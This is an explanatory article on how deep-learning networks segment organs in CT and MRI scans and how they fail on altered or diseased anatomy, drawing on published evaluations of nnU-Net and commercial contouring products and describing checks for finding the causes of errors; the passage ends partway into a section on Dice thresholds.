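# Reliability of deep-learning medical image segmentation on altered and diseased anatomy

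## How a segmentation network draws an organ, and the ways it can be wrong

Medical image segmentation is the outlining of organs, tumours and other structures in scans, mostly computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The result is a mask, the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that a person or program assigns to a structure. Outlining a liver by hand can take up to 90 minutes per patient (Gotra, Sivakumaran and colleagues, 2017, *Liver segmentation*). Neural networks are far quicker and do well on anatomy that is common in their training scans. They are much less reliable on altered anatomy, where surgery, disease, an implant or a rare variation has changed the body. The resulting errors can be large, and a wrong mask may look as clean on the screen as a correct one.

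### The scan as a grid of numbers

A network receives a CT scan as a three-dimensional grid of numbers. In KiTS 2019, a public competition in outlining kidneys and kidney tumours, the median scan has 107 slices of 512 by 512 voxels, or about 28 million voxels in total (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*). Each voxel measures 0.78 by 0.78 mm within the slice and 3 mm from slice to slice. At that size, a right kidney of 185 ml, the mean volume in *Building Large-Scale Quantitative Imaging Databases with Multi-Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fills about 100,000 voxels, and a liver of 1,860 ml fills about a million.

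Each number is a density value in Hounsfield units (HU). It expresses how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, on a scale with water at 0 and air at −1000:

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

where μ is the tissue's attenuation coefficient, its rate of absorption. A healthy liver measures 50 to 65 HU on a scan without contrast agent (an injected fluid that brightens vessels and organs), and *Diagnostic accuracy of a noninvasive hepatic ultrasound score* counts a liver below 48 HU as fatty. Kidney tissue lies at roughly 20 to 45 HU. On such a scan the two organs are therefore close in value, and a fatty liver can match the kidney that touches it.

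The values for the same tissue also vary between scans. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, Hounsfield units are a relative scale affected by X-ray energy, scanner design and reconstruction software. Contrast agent has a larger effect. In *Utilizing fully-automated 3D organ segmentation for hepatic steatosis assessment*, one patient's fatty liver measured 36 HU before the injection and 105 HU after it. Ordinary MRI has no fixed scale, so software usually rescales each scan by its own mean and spread.

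### One scan through a U-Net

Most medical segmentation tools descend from the U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. Later versions work in three dimensions, and an abdominal CT scan passes through one as follows.

The software first resamples the scan to a standard voxel size, because the network works in voxels rather than millimetres. It also cuts off extreme density values and rescales the rest. A whole scan at full resolution rarely fits in a graphics card's memory, so the software divides it into overlapping blocks called patches, which the network processes one at a time. The network cannot use anything outside a patch to label the voxels inside it.

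The first half of the network, the encoder, consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, usually 3 by 3 by 3 voxels, over the patch and computes a weighted sum at every position, using weights learned in training. The output is a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The encoder then shrinks the grid, typically by half along each axis, doubles the number of maps, and repeats the process until the grid is only a few voxels across. Each position in that coarse grid summarizes a large part of the patch, so it holds plenty of information about the surroundings but very little about exact location.

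The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again step by step. On its own it would produce blurred borders, because shrinking the grid discarded fine detail. Skip connections restore that detail by copying the encoder's maps of matching resolution at each step and joining them to the decoder's. The label of a voxel therefore depends on both local texture and what lies around it.

That dependence on surroundings helps in an ordinary body but can mislead a network where a surgeon has removed or moved nearby organs. *The utility of automatic segmentation of kidney MRI in chronic kidney disease* describes a network that outlined the right and left kidneys separately. Its accuracy tended to fall in patients whose kidneys lay in thick fat, away from the liver and spleen, so the paper concludes that the network used those two organs as landmarks. This is inferred from which scans went badly,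 not measured directly, but it fits the network's design.

At the end the network gives every voxel one score per class, for example liver, right kidney and background. A formula called softmax turns the scores *a* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If a voxel scores 2 for liver, 1 for kidney and 0 for background, these scores become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Where patches overlap, the software averages their probabilities, giving more weight to the centre of each patch because accuracy drops towards the edges. It then assigns the voxel to the class with the highest probability, here the liver. A network that outlines a single structure usually compares the probability with a threshold instead, commonly 0.5.

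This last step gives a voxel the same label whether that label scored 0.51 or 0.99, so the mask does not show how close the decision was. Every voxel also receives one of the listed labels, even if it shows scar tissue or a displaced loop of bowel that resembles nothing in the training scans. That label is not necessarily "background".

### What nnU-Net configures

A U-Net leaves many settings open, and they strongly affect the results. In the KiTS 2019 competition, the 15 best entries all came from the U-Net family, but entries with the same type of network were spread across the ranking. nnU-Net ("no new net"), software that Isensee and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a plain U-Net and chooses the settings automatically. The user supplies scans and outlines, and the software measures image sizes, voxel sizes and density ranges to set the standard voxel size, patch size, network depth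 and number of patches per training step. The training schedule and the loss stay fixed.

nnU-Net makes a few choices by trial. By default it trains a two-dimensional U-Net, a three-dimensional one and, for large images, a cascade in which one network makes a coarse mask and another refines it. It compares them by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training scans into five parts and scores each part with a network trained on the other four. It then uses the best configuration or pair of configurations. It also uses cross-validation to check whether deleting everything except the largest connected piece of a mask improves the results. The deletion removes stray specks but not errors attached to the organ.

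nnU-Net led the field on 29 of 49 competition tasks in 2019, and it has aged well. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) found that most methods of the following years failed to beat the original under careful comparison. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario*, ranked it first of seven networks on abdominal CT scans of patients who had not had surgery. Researchers tend to run it with its default settings, as in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025), on the ground that manual changes would defeat its purpose. All this makes it the usual baseline. But its trials draw only on the training scans. If every patient there has two kidneys, cross-validation cannot reveal what a configuration does in a patient with one.

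### Training on outlined scans

Training needs scans with reference outlines, the expert-drawn masks that many papers call ground truth. The network predicts a patch, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the reference outline, and an algorithm adjusts the filter weights slightly to reduce the loss. nnU-Net does this 250,000 times. Its loss is the sum of two parts. Cross-entropy works voxel by voxel:

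$$L_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of voxels and *pᵢ* is the probability the network assigned to the correct class at voxel *i*. The loss at a voxel is 0 when *pᵢ* is 1 and rises steeply as *pᵢ* nears 0.

Cross-entropy alone has a weakness with small structures. One kidney takes up less than 0.4% of the voxels in a typical KiTS scan, so a network that labelled everything as background would be right more than 99% of the time. The Dice loss, which measures overlap for the structure as a whole, counters this:

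$$L_{Dice} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i g_i + \varepsilon}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i g_i + \varepsilon}$$

In this formula, *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of the structure at voxel *i*, *gᵢ* is 1 inside the reference outline and 0 outside, and ε is a small constant that matters when an organ is absent. Rickmann, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *HALOS* that some programs add ε only to the denominator. A network that correctly draws no gallbladder in a patient without one then gets a loss of 1, the worst possible, whereas the formula above gives 0. The choice of loss also affects the size of the masks.

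### When the new scans differ from the training scans

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the scans a network was trained on and the scans it is used on. The scanner, scan settings or contrast agent may differ, which changes the numbers in the grid but not the body, or the anatomy itself may differ. These two forms of shift call for different remedies. Rickmann and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both observe that research on shift has mostly dealt with scanners and settings.

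Standard training already offers some protection against a change of scanner. nnU-Net randomly alters brightness, contrast, noise and sharpness during training, and it also rotates, scales and mirrors the patches. None of these changes removes a kidney or moves the bowel into the space it left. Examples of such anatomy have to come from real patients, who are scarce in training data, or from deliberate simulation. Gallbladder removal is one of the most common abdominal operations, yet Rickmann and colleagues counted only 701 people without a gallbladder among 19,000 (3.7%) in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Public segmentation datasets rarely include such cases.

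The two forms overlap somewhat. A fatty liver, for example, is a disease of the organ, but it appears in the network's input mostly as a change in density values.

### The kinds of error

Take a patient whose right kidney lies against the underside of the liver, and a network that outlines both.

Leakage means that a mask spreads past the true boundary of its organ into a neighbouring structure. In this patient, the liver mask might extend into the upper half of the kidney. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* links one faulty liver outline from the product MIM to an adjacent right kidney of similar density. In another patient, all four products included the gallbladder in the liver. Reviewers in *Evaluation of clinical applicability of automated liver parenchyma segmentation* found liver masks on MRI that leaked into the heart,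 spleen, stomach and right kidney.

The word also has unrelated meanings. Data leakage is an experimental flaw in which information from the test scans gets into training and makes the results look too good. A surgical leak is fluid escaping from a join or a cut surface after an operation.

Over-segmentation means that a mask wrongly includes voxels, whether or not they are attached to the rest of it. Leakage is over-segmentation that spreads outward while staying connected to the rest of the mask. A liver mask that is one voxel too thick all round, or that has a separate speck in the spleen, is over-segmented but has not leaked. Papers often do not distinguish the two terms. *A pipeline for automated deep learning liver segmentation (PADLLS)*, for example, uses "oversegmentation" for a liver mask that included a large portion of the spleen.

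Under-segmentation is the reverse error, in which a mask misses part or all of a structure that is present. It often accompanies leakage, because the highest-probability rule gives each voxel a single label. If the liver mask leaks into the upper half of the kidney, the kidney mask loses that half. This need not happen with a separate network for each organ, because the masks can overlap. Disease can also cause under-segmentation. The reviewers of the MRI liver masks thought that larger dents and holes in the surface were most likely missed lesions.

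Organ hallucination is a predicted mask for an organ that is absent. If a surgeon has removed the right kidney and the network still draws one, perhaps out of bowel that has moved into the gap, the whole mask is false. Rickmann and colleagues tested an nnU-Net design on MRI scans of 352 people without a gallbladder, and it drew one in about 26% of them. Nine of its 42 training scans came from patients without a gallbladder, so a few examples of absence were not enough to prevent the error. The 26% counts every scan with even one false voxel, so it includes specks as well as whole phantom organs.

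### The Dice score

The usual measure of agreement between a mask *A* and a reference outline *B* is the Dice score, twice their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no overlap. Suppose a patient's liver measures 1,860 ml and the right kidney 185 ml, and the liver mask is exact except that it includes 90 ml of the kidney. The liver scores 2 × 1,860 / (1,950 + 1,860) = 0.98. The kidney, with 95 ml left in its mask, scores 2 × 95 / (95 + 185) = 0.68. The same 90 ml error affects both scores, but someone who looked only at the liver's would probably be satisfied.

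If an organ is absent and the network draws nothing, the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Rickmann and colleagues set the score to 1 in that case, and to 0 if the network draws anything.

### Where the errors end up

Clinical software treats the mask as correct. It calculates an organ's volume by multiplying the number of voxels in the mask by the volume of one voxel, so each wrong voxel changes the result by one voxel's volume.

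Surgeons who plan to remove part of a liver compare the volume that will remain with the total. Gotra and colleagues give minimum shares of 20% for a normal liver, 30% for a moderately diseased one and 40% for a cirrhotic one, and call these limits somewhat flexible. If 350 ml of a normal 1,860 ml liver would remain, the share is 18.8%, which is too low. If the mask wrongly includes 90 ml of the right kidney, next to the part to be removed, the calculated share falls to 17.9% and is still too low. If it instead includes 90 ml of the stomach, next to the left part that will remain, the calculated share rises to 22.6% and the operation appears safe.

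In radiotherapy, the planning software calculates each organ's dose from the voxels in its mask. If the upper half of the kidney is labelled "liver" and a beam passes through it, the kidney's reported dose comes out too low. Luo and colleagues warn of side effects in healthy organs and of under-treated tumours. The harm from a bad mask depends on the calculation, though. *Deep Learning Renal Segmentation for Fully Automated Radiation Dose Estimation* used kidney masks to estimate the dose from radioactive drugs, and even its poorer masks covered a part of each kidney where the drug's uptake was often representative of the whole organ. Such a mask would give a badly wrong kidney volume but might still give a usable average dose.

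## Recognising the failures in clinical scans

A reviewer can look at a mask slice by slice, as an outline or coloured overlay on the scan, or rotate it as a 3D surface. Slices are usually axial (horizontal cuts through the body), but they can also be coronal (vertical cuts seen from the front) or sagittal (vertical cuts seen from the side). Some errors are obvious in one view and almost invisible in another.

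The 3D surface is a good place to start checking a mask, because an organ of the wrong shape is easy to spot there. In *Evaluation of clinical applicability of automated liver parenchyma segmentation*, Nainamalai and colleagues (2022) had radiologists and surgeons judge liver masks for 19 MRI scans of patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The reviewers studied the 3D model first, then axial slices with a transparent overlay. Large areas of excess mask were obvious on the model, and the slices confirmed which organ the mask had leaked into. Dents and holes in the model suggested a missed tumour, but the reviewers needed the slices to be sure.

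The reviewers judged 7 of the 19 masks fit for planning an operation without correction. Nineteen scans are too few for a precise rate, but the result contrasts sharply with the network's mean Dice score of 0.97 on 25 other scans from the same trial. The flaw that mattered most to the reviewers was a tumour wholly or partly missing from the mask, which happened in some masks that were otherwise nearly perfect.

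### Four commercial products on 111 patients

Fan and colleagues (2025) catalogued segmentation errors in several organs in *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*. They ran four radiotherapy products (Limbus Contour, MIM Contour ProtégéAI, Radformation AutoContour and Siemens syngo.via) on CT scans of 111 patients and compared the masks of the liver, stomach and kidneys with the outlines the hospital had used for treatment. Data collection was incomplete, so the number of masks differs between products, and MIM and Siemens did not yet offer a stomach mask.

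To find the worst masks they used the Dice score and the 95% Hausdorff distance (HD95), which measures the gap between two outlines in millimetres. It is the value that 95% of the distances from points on one outline to the other outline do not exceed. For each product and organ they took the lower and upper quartiles of each score, *Q₁* and *Q₃*, and counted a mask as an outlier if

$$\mathrm{Dice} < Q_1 - w\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{HD95} > Q_3 + w\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

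They set *w* to 1.5 for the liver and kidneys and to 0.5 for the stomach, which gave them more stomach cases to study. A physicist, a physics resident and a radiation oncologist then looked for the causes of each outlier. They sorted these causes into six categories: contouring convention, image quality, abnormal anatomy of the organ itself, abnormal anatomy nearby, devices such as stents, and everything else. One outlier could have several causes.

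The table gives the most common findings for each product. Barium is a contrast drink that looks bright white on CT. The renal pelvis is the space in the middle of the kidney where urine collects.

| Organ | Product | Outliers | Commonest findings among the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Limbus | 6 of 68 masks | Stent or drain in the bile ducts (4) |
| Liver | MIM | 11 of 105 | Fragmented mask (5); stomach included, with barium in it (5) |
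| Liver | Radformation | 13 of 105 | Heart or stomach included (12) |
| Liver | Siemens | 8 of 99 | Gallbladder, inferior vena cava, duodenum or right kidney included (5) |
| Stomach | Limbus | 12 of 63 | Incomplete stomach, with barium in it (10) |
| Stomach | Radformation | 25 of 101 | Incomplete stomach, with barium in it (21) |
| Kidneys | Limbus | 15 of 130 | Fragmented mask (10) |
| Kidneys | MIM | 26 of 208 | Fragmented mask, after contrast injection (25) |
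| Kidneys | Radformation | 25 of 210 | Disagreement over the renal pelvis (19) |
| Kidneys | Siemens | 23 of 204 | Disagreement over the renal pelvis (18) |

The last two rows mostly reflect a difference in convention. A widely used American radiotherapy guideline counts the renal pelvis as part of the kidney. Radformation and Siemens followed it, but the hospital's own outlines sometimes left the pelvis out, and Limbus always did. Conventions also explain some of the liver outliers. A stent or drain lets gas into the bile ducts, and no guideline settles whether that region belongs to the liver. In one patient the hospital included the gas and Limbus tried to exclude it; in another it was the other way round. A reviewer who finds a consistent difference of this kind should check the definitions before concluding that the network failed.

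The outlier rule compares each mask only with other masks from the same product, so the number of outliers is not a failure rate. Siemens had a median liver Dice score of 0.952 with a narrow spread, and Radformation had 0.919 with a spread three times as wide. The lowest liver score was 0.894 for Siemens and 0.673 for Radformation. If the quartiles lie evenly around the median, a liver mask becomes an outlier below about 0.92 for Siemens and below about 0.81 for Radformation. A mask that scored 0.90 would therefore be an outlier for Siemens but not for Radformation. For this reason, Fan and colleagues warn against using the counts to rank the products.

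The masks also date from June 2021 to July 2022. All four products have had upgrades since, and Radformation has bought Limbus. A pattern in the table may no longer exist in the version a hospital uses today, so the study is more useful as a list of errors to look for.

### Failure rates in ordinary and unusual patients

Measuring a failure rate requires a fixed threshold for failure and a series of patients who were not selected for their errors. Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, provided both for Mirada's DLC Expert, a product for head and neck radiotherapy. They scored its masks in 50 patients with carefully checked outlines, set the threshold for each organ at three standard deviations below the mean Dice score, and applied it to 500 further patients.

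Of 2,000 masks of the brainstem, the lower jaw and the two parotid (salivary) glands, 44 scored below the limit. The manual outline was at fault in 20 of these. The other 24 were gross failures, a rate of 1.2%. Temple and Rowbottom traced 15 to unusual anatomy, four to streaks from dental metal and three to the patient's position, and found no cause for the other two. But the limit was lenient. A right parotid mask failed only if it scored below 0.51, so many masks that needed substantial editing would have passed.

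The 1.2% is also an average over all patients. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) deliberately included unusual patients when they tested RatoGuide, a Japanese product, in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*. Tozuka and one co-author hold stock in RatoGuide's maker. Four reviewers graded the masks, and a mask failed if at least two of them thought that it needed complete redrawing or that the software had not recognised the organ.

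The chest group had 20 typical patients and 15 atypical ones, ten with a collapsed lung and five with a pacemaker. Segmentation of the aorta failed in 10% of the typical patients and 60% of the atypical ones. For the heart, the failure rates were 0% and 27%. The mean Dice score over all chest organs fell only from 0.856 to 0.808, which barely reflects these failures. All the failed heart segmentations were in patients with a collapsed lung, which displaces the heart and great vessels, and none were in patients with pacemakers, despite the metal. In the pelvis, segmentation of the seminal vesicles failed in none of the ten typical patients and in 9 of the 24 who had a hip replacement, excess gas in the rectum or an injected gel that pushes the rectum away from the prostate. The differences in failure rate are large, although the groups are small.

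Implants may cause serious segmentation errors in some networks but not in others. *Quantitative and automatic plan-of-the-day assessment to facilitate adaptive radiotherapy in cervical cancer* tested a network trained without any patients who had an intrauterine device. In the one test patient who had one, the network mis-segmented the treatment target at two of five sessions.

### Leakage into a neighbouring organ

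Leakage is easiest to see on a slice that cuts across the border between the two organs. An axial slice suits a liver mask that has spread sideways into the stomach or spleen. A coronal slice is better for a leak between the liver and the heart, because the heart lies above the liver. On the 3D surface, a large leak looks like an extra lobe, but only a slice shows which organ the lobe belongs to.

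Gotra and colleagues report that liver masks on CT most often go wrong at the borders with the stomach, spleen, heart, diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs. The border at the top of the liver is also blurred because a single voxel there can contain both liver and heart, which gives it an intermediate value.

Such weak borders usually occur where neighbouring tissues have similar density. Among the outliers of Fan and colleagues, liver masks included a tumour beneath the liver, the inferior vena cava (the large vein behind it) and fluid in the abdomen. In one patient, an enlarged liver extended far down against the right kidney. The scan was taken after the contrast agent had passed into the renal pelvis and no longer brightened the kidney tissue, and the kidney masks of all the products were less accurate.

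Liver masks can also leak into organs of very different density. Radformation's liver mask sometimes extended into a stomach full of barium, which is far brighter than liver. Of its 12 outliers that included the heart or stomach, nine had barium. All of MIM's liver masks that included the stomach came from scans with barium, but MIM drew other livers correctly with barium present. Barium can also degrade the image around it. In one scan it absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that streaks blurred the borders between the liver, heart and stomach, and the Limbus liver mask became ragged and extended into the heart. Radformation's liver and stomach masks could overlap without the software rejecting either, and because no voxel can belong to both organs, any overlap proves an error.

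Tumour masks can also include neighbouring structures. Takemura, Miyake and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, trained a U-Net on CT scans of tumours in the front of the chest, between the lungs. They tested it on 164 patients from 121 hospitals that had supplied no training scans, and the mean Dice score was 0.82. They sorted the errors into over-segmentation and under-segmentation. In the over-segmented cases, the tumour mask included the ascending aorta, the first part of the main artery from the heart, or fluid in the sac around the heart. Both lie directly against tumours in this region.

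In the pelvis, *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* describes a bladder mask that included an enlarged prostate and a rectal cancer target that included nearby bowel. One of the jaw masks that Temple and Rowbottom examined included a metal surgical plate, an error that is easy to see on an axial slice because the plate is bright.

### Airway masks that leak into the lung

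Airway masks can leak because the wall that should contain them can be thinner than a voxel. *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* describes the classic method, which starts from a point in the windpipe and keeps adding connected voxels with the density of air. The airway wall, at about 0 HU, should stop the growth, but in practice the mask leaks into the lung tissue. That tissue is about 90% air, and emphysema, a disease that destroys it, can bring its density close to that of the airways.

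Thin walls make this worse. If a wall 0.15 mm thick crosses a voxel 1 mm wide, with air at −1000 HU on one side and lung at −900 HU on the other, the voxel averages about −810 HU. One set of rules quoted in *A Precise Pulmonary Airway Tree Segmentation Method* treats values below −950 HU as airway, values above −775 HU as not airway, and values in between as uncertain, which includes the wall in this example. A strict threshold loses the small branches, and a loose one lets the mask leak through the wall.

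On the 3D surface, a healthy airway tree looks like bare branches that taper as they divide, and a leak looks like a clump or cloud at the end of a branch. A leak is much harder to spot on a single axial slice, where it appears as a dark patch in a dark lung. Small leaks affect the mask's shape more than its volume, which affects how they should be scored.

### A missing part of an organ

Masks often end too early, which is hard to notice in the axial view because each slice that has a mask may look right and the slices beyond it show no outline. The missing part is obvious in a coronal or sagittal slice. Temple and Rowbottom show a right parotid mask that stops at the level where streaks from dental metal begin. The mask closely matched the manual outline on the slices that had both. Its HD95, calculated slice by slice, was 7.6 mm, far within the limit of 22.8 mm, although the mask was a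 gross failure by its Dice score. In another patient, whose head had rolled about 7° to one side, the brainstem mask was too short.

Tozuka and colleagues found oesophagus masks that broke off abruptly along their length. The reviewers still accepted these, because adding a few slices is quick, but failed masks with ragged borders on many slices. Their verdicts therefore reflect how much work a mask needs to correct. Left unrepaired, a gap can distort the dose calculation. In one patient, the rectum mask missed the part next to the tumour, where the dose is highest. The calculated dose to the hottest 2% of the rectum was 4.25 Gy too low, so a plan that exceeded the 61 Gy limit appeared to meet it.

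The stomach contours left out the part containing barium. Fan and colleagues suspect that too few of the training scans included barium. Without barium, the stomach is hard to distinguish from the bowel and liver around it. Food and gas add to the difficulty, and seven of Radformation's 25 stomach outliers included some bowel. The most unusual anatomy in the study was a stomach that lay entirely on the right side of the body, at the level of the heart. Limbus missed its right and rear parts, and Radformation contoured only a tiny volume lower in the body.

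Takemura and colleagues found partial or complete misses mainly in small tumours and in those that stood out poorly from their surroundings. Tumours in the 17 scans with the highest Dice scores were significantly larger than those in the 17 scans with the lowest. The average density of the tumours did not differ significantly between the two groups, but this comparison did not measure their contrast with the tissue next to them, so the evidence for the role of low contrast comes only from the reviewers' observations.

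The extra error on small tumours was mostly under-segmentation. The missed fraction, the share of a tumour's voxels that the mask leaves out, averaged 13% for tumours over 8 cm and 25% for those under 5 cm. Precision, the share of predicted voxels that belong to the tumour, fell only from 0.86 to 0.81.

*The feasibility of training nnU-Net to segment pediatric Wilms tumor* found the same pattern in a childhood kidney cancer. The patients with the worst masks all had tumours under 13 ml, compared with a median above 300 ml, and several of these tumours were cystic or necrotic. One child with tumours in both kidneys got no mask from any version of the network, including the one trained on 45 patients. An empty mask is easy to notice when the reviewer knows that a tumour exists, but on a screening scan it looks the same as a healthy result.

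A less obvious error is to label part of one lung lobe as another. In the right lung, a thin fissure separates the middle lobe from the upper. Amini and Klein (2025), in *Lung lobe segmentation*, found that the tools they tested had difficulty with this fissure, so the masks labelled part of the middle lobe as upper lobe. The outer surface of the lung still looks correct, but on a coronal or sagittal slice the border between the two colours does not follow the fine line of the fissure. Disease can obscure the fissures entirely, and *LobePrior segments lung lobes on computed tomography images* calls lobe segmentation in lungs with extensive opacities an open challenge.

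### Fragmented masks

A fragmented mask has gaps, disconnected islands, or slices where the organ's label disappears and then returns. The fragmentation is immediately visible on a 3D surface rendering. On axial slices the reviewer has to scroll to recognise it, because any single slice may look like a small under-segmentation.

MIM's kidney masks are the clearest example of fragmentation. Of its 26 kidney outliers, 25 came from scans with injected contrast agent, and all 25 were fragmented. This is surprising because contrast agent makes the kidney's border sharper to the human eye. Of the ten fragmented Limbus kidney masks, six came from scans with contrast and four from scans without, and Fan and colleagues could not identify the cause. Five of MIM's liver masks were also fragmented, some where the liver's border was clear.

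They regard such masks as clinically unacceptable, because a user cannot repair them with a few small edits and so saves no time. Fragments also make it unsafe to clean a mask by keeping only its largest connected piece, because if a kidney mask has split in two, this removes half of the real kidney.

### An organ that is not there

Organ hallucination is the hardest error to see on the 3D surface, because the hallucinated organ can have a normal shape in a normal place. The reviewer needs an axial slice to see which tissue lies under the mask, and the patient's surgical history to know that the organ should be absent. Luo and colleagues found this error for more than one organ in patients who had undergone various operations.

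Amini and Klein collected 164 chest CT scans of patients who were having their lung function measured before possible surgery. In 35 of the scans a lobe was missing, because a surgeon had removed it or because it had collapsed completely. They ran three free tools, MOOSE, TotalSegmentator and LungMask. Each tool drew the missing lobe in all 35 scans, except that LungMask correctly left out one collapsed left upper lobe.

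After surgeons remove a lobe, the remaining lung expands into the space. A mask for the absent lobe is therefore likely to cover lung that belongs to a neighbouring lobe, and the total lung volume may still be right. Doctors combine the lobe masks with a nuclear scan of blood flow or breathing to estimate how much function each lobe contributes, and so how much a patient would keep after an operation. A mask for an absent lobe makes this estimate wrong by crediting that lobe with function that belongs to the others. The warning signs on the scan are surgical clips, a shifted heart or a fissure in an odd position. Clips also cause streaks on CT and distort the signal on MRI.

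### Left and right

On an axial slice in the usual display, the patient's right side is on the viewer's left. Left-right errors are easiest to see on a coronal slice or a 3D model with a separate colour for each label, which shows both sides at once. Sometimes the swap affects only part of an organ. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (Rassekh, 2026) cites an earlier competition entry built on nnU-Net that labelled parts of the left kidney as right kidney and made the same error with the adrenal glands. The entry's developers fixed this with a rule that assigns the side by position.

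Position stops being a reliable guide when a patient's organs are on the opposite side from usual. In situs inversus totalis, which affects about 1 person in 10,000, the organs of the chest and abdomen mirror their usual arrangement. Rassekh imitated this by flipping abdominal CT scans from left to right. He ran TotalSegmentator on 180 scans and their mirror images, and CADS, a similar whole-body tool, on 120 of these pairs. He then flipped the masks from the mirrored scans back and compared them with the masks from the originals.

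Both tools labelled each kidney by the side of the image on which it lay, which is correct because a kidney on the left side of the body is the left kidney. They did much worse on unpaired organs. The Dice score between the two masks was 0.00 for the spleen and at most 0.01 for the gallbladder and the inferior vena cava, and it averaged between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In the example that Rassekh shows, the spleen label lies over the liver and the liver label over the spleen, so a list of organ volumes would still contain an entry for each.

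The test uses no reference outlines, so these scores measure only how well each tool agrees with itself. A mirrored scan is also only a simple model of a real patient, who may have further anomalies. Still, the effect is large enough to leave little doubt about the spleen and liver, and a full-resolution run of TotalSegmentator on 20 scans gave the same result. The two tools also tended to fail on the same scans, with a correlation of 0.83 between their liver scores, so agreement between them would have given a reviewer little reassurance. Neither tool gave a warning, and Rassekh suggests looking at where the liver and spleen actually lie before using the masks.

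## Finding out why the network failed

A liver mask may score badly because the network failed, because the reference outline is wrong, or because the scan file gives the wrong voxel size. It saves work to do the easiest checks first: the reference outline, then the scan's orientation and spacing, then the network's probabilities. The next steps are to alter the scan and rerun the network, and finally to search the training data for similar patients. A hospital using a closed commercial product may not have access to the probabilities or the training scans, but it can do the other checks.

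### The reference outline

Nearly half of the low scores that Temple and Rowbottom investigated came from faulty manual outlines. Outlines of diseased organs are especially doubtful, because whoever drew them had to decide whether to count the diseased tissue as part of the organ.

Hofmanninger, Prayer and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem*, trained one U-Net on 36 public lung scans from a 2017 radiotherapy competition and another on 36 routine scans from their own hospital. On the competition's test scans, the competition-trained network had a mean Dice score of 0.97 and the hospital-trained network 0.93. On 20 random scans from the hospital, the competition-trained network scored 0.85 and the hospital-trained network 0.92. The competition's outlines mostly leave out tumours and sometimes leave out collapsed lung.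 The researchers attribute the hospital-trained network's lower score on the competition scans to dense diseased lung, which it included and the outlines did not. The hospital's outlines include fluid around the lung, which is strictly outside it, so some of the gap on the hospital scans may also come from a difference in definition.

Outlines can also contain plain mistakes. In a public collection of 318 patients with lung cancer, Hofmanninger and colleagues found corrupted tumour outlines in 23. Outlines that come partly from another network can lack whole organs. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,290 scans to train a network that outlines 126 structures, and filled gaps in the published outlines with the predictions of existing networks. They checked all the results and had to edit the outlines in 218 of 374 scans in one MRI collection, mostly because structures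 were missing.

### Orientation and spacing

A scan file's header records how the voxel grid is oriented in the body and how large each voxel is. Segmentation software uses the header to reorient and resample the scan, so a wrong header can give the network a mirrored, stretched or shrunken image of the body.

Rassekh made his mirrored patients in a similar way, by flipping the grid of numbers and leaving the header unchanged. An ordinary scan with left and right reversed in its header would give the network the same kind of input, and the network would probably also miss the spleen. If the liver appears on the patient's left, an earlier scan or the medical notes will usually show whether the patient's anatomy is unusual or the file is wrong.

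Hémon and colleagues converted all their scans to one orientation. They checked that each outline lay on its image, that the density scale was right, that left and right were correct, and that structures such as vertebrae were numbered consistently. They also looked for organs with implausible volumes. They corrected or dropped scans whose file headers they could not trust.

Spacing errors are harder to see, because a heart at the wrong scale still looks like a heart. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images*, trained a U-Net on heart MRI scans of 3,975 people from the UK Biobank, all from one scanner with pixels 1.8 mm wide. Their test scans from other hospitals had pixels between 0.78 and 2.3 mm. The network works in pixels, and a heart 100 mm wide covers 56 pixels at 1.8 mm but 128 at 0.78 mm, so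 Chen and colleagues resampled every scan to 1.25 mm. Without this step, the mean Dice score for the right ventricle fell from 0.750 to 0.575 on 100 patients from a French hospital, but only from 0.878 to 0.864 on new UK Biobank scans, so testing only on scans from the training source would have missed almost all of the problem.

### The probability map

If the outline and the file are sound, the next step is to view the network's probability for the organ at each voxel as a colour map over the scan.

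A leak with probabilities near 0.5 suggests that the tissue on the two sides of the border is hard to tell apart, and the scan may not show the border. If part of an organ is missing from the mask but has probabilities of 0.3 or 0.4, a lower threshold would bring it back. Values close to 0 or 1 in the wrong place are a worse sign, because no threshold will repair the mask and the cause is more likely what the network learned in training.

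A single network can also be confidently wrong. Hémon and colleagues show a mass in the kidney that their network labelled as kidney, and a pancreas that it outlined only in part. In both cases the entropy was low, meaning that the network gave most of the probability to one class. Yet the networks from the different cross-validation folds disagreed. nnU-Net trains five such networks anyway, so it is worth comparing their masks before deciding that an error is a confident one.

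### Why the best threshold for the Dice score is below 0.5

Including a voxel whenever it is more likely than not to belong to the organ maximises the number of correctly labelled voxels, but not the Dice score.

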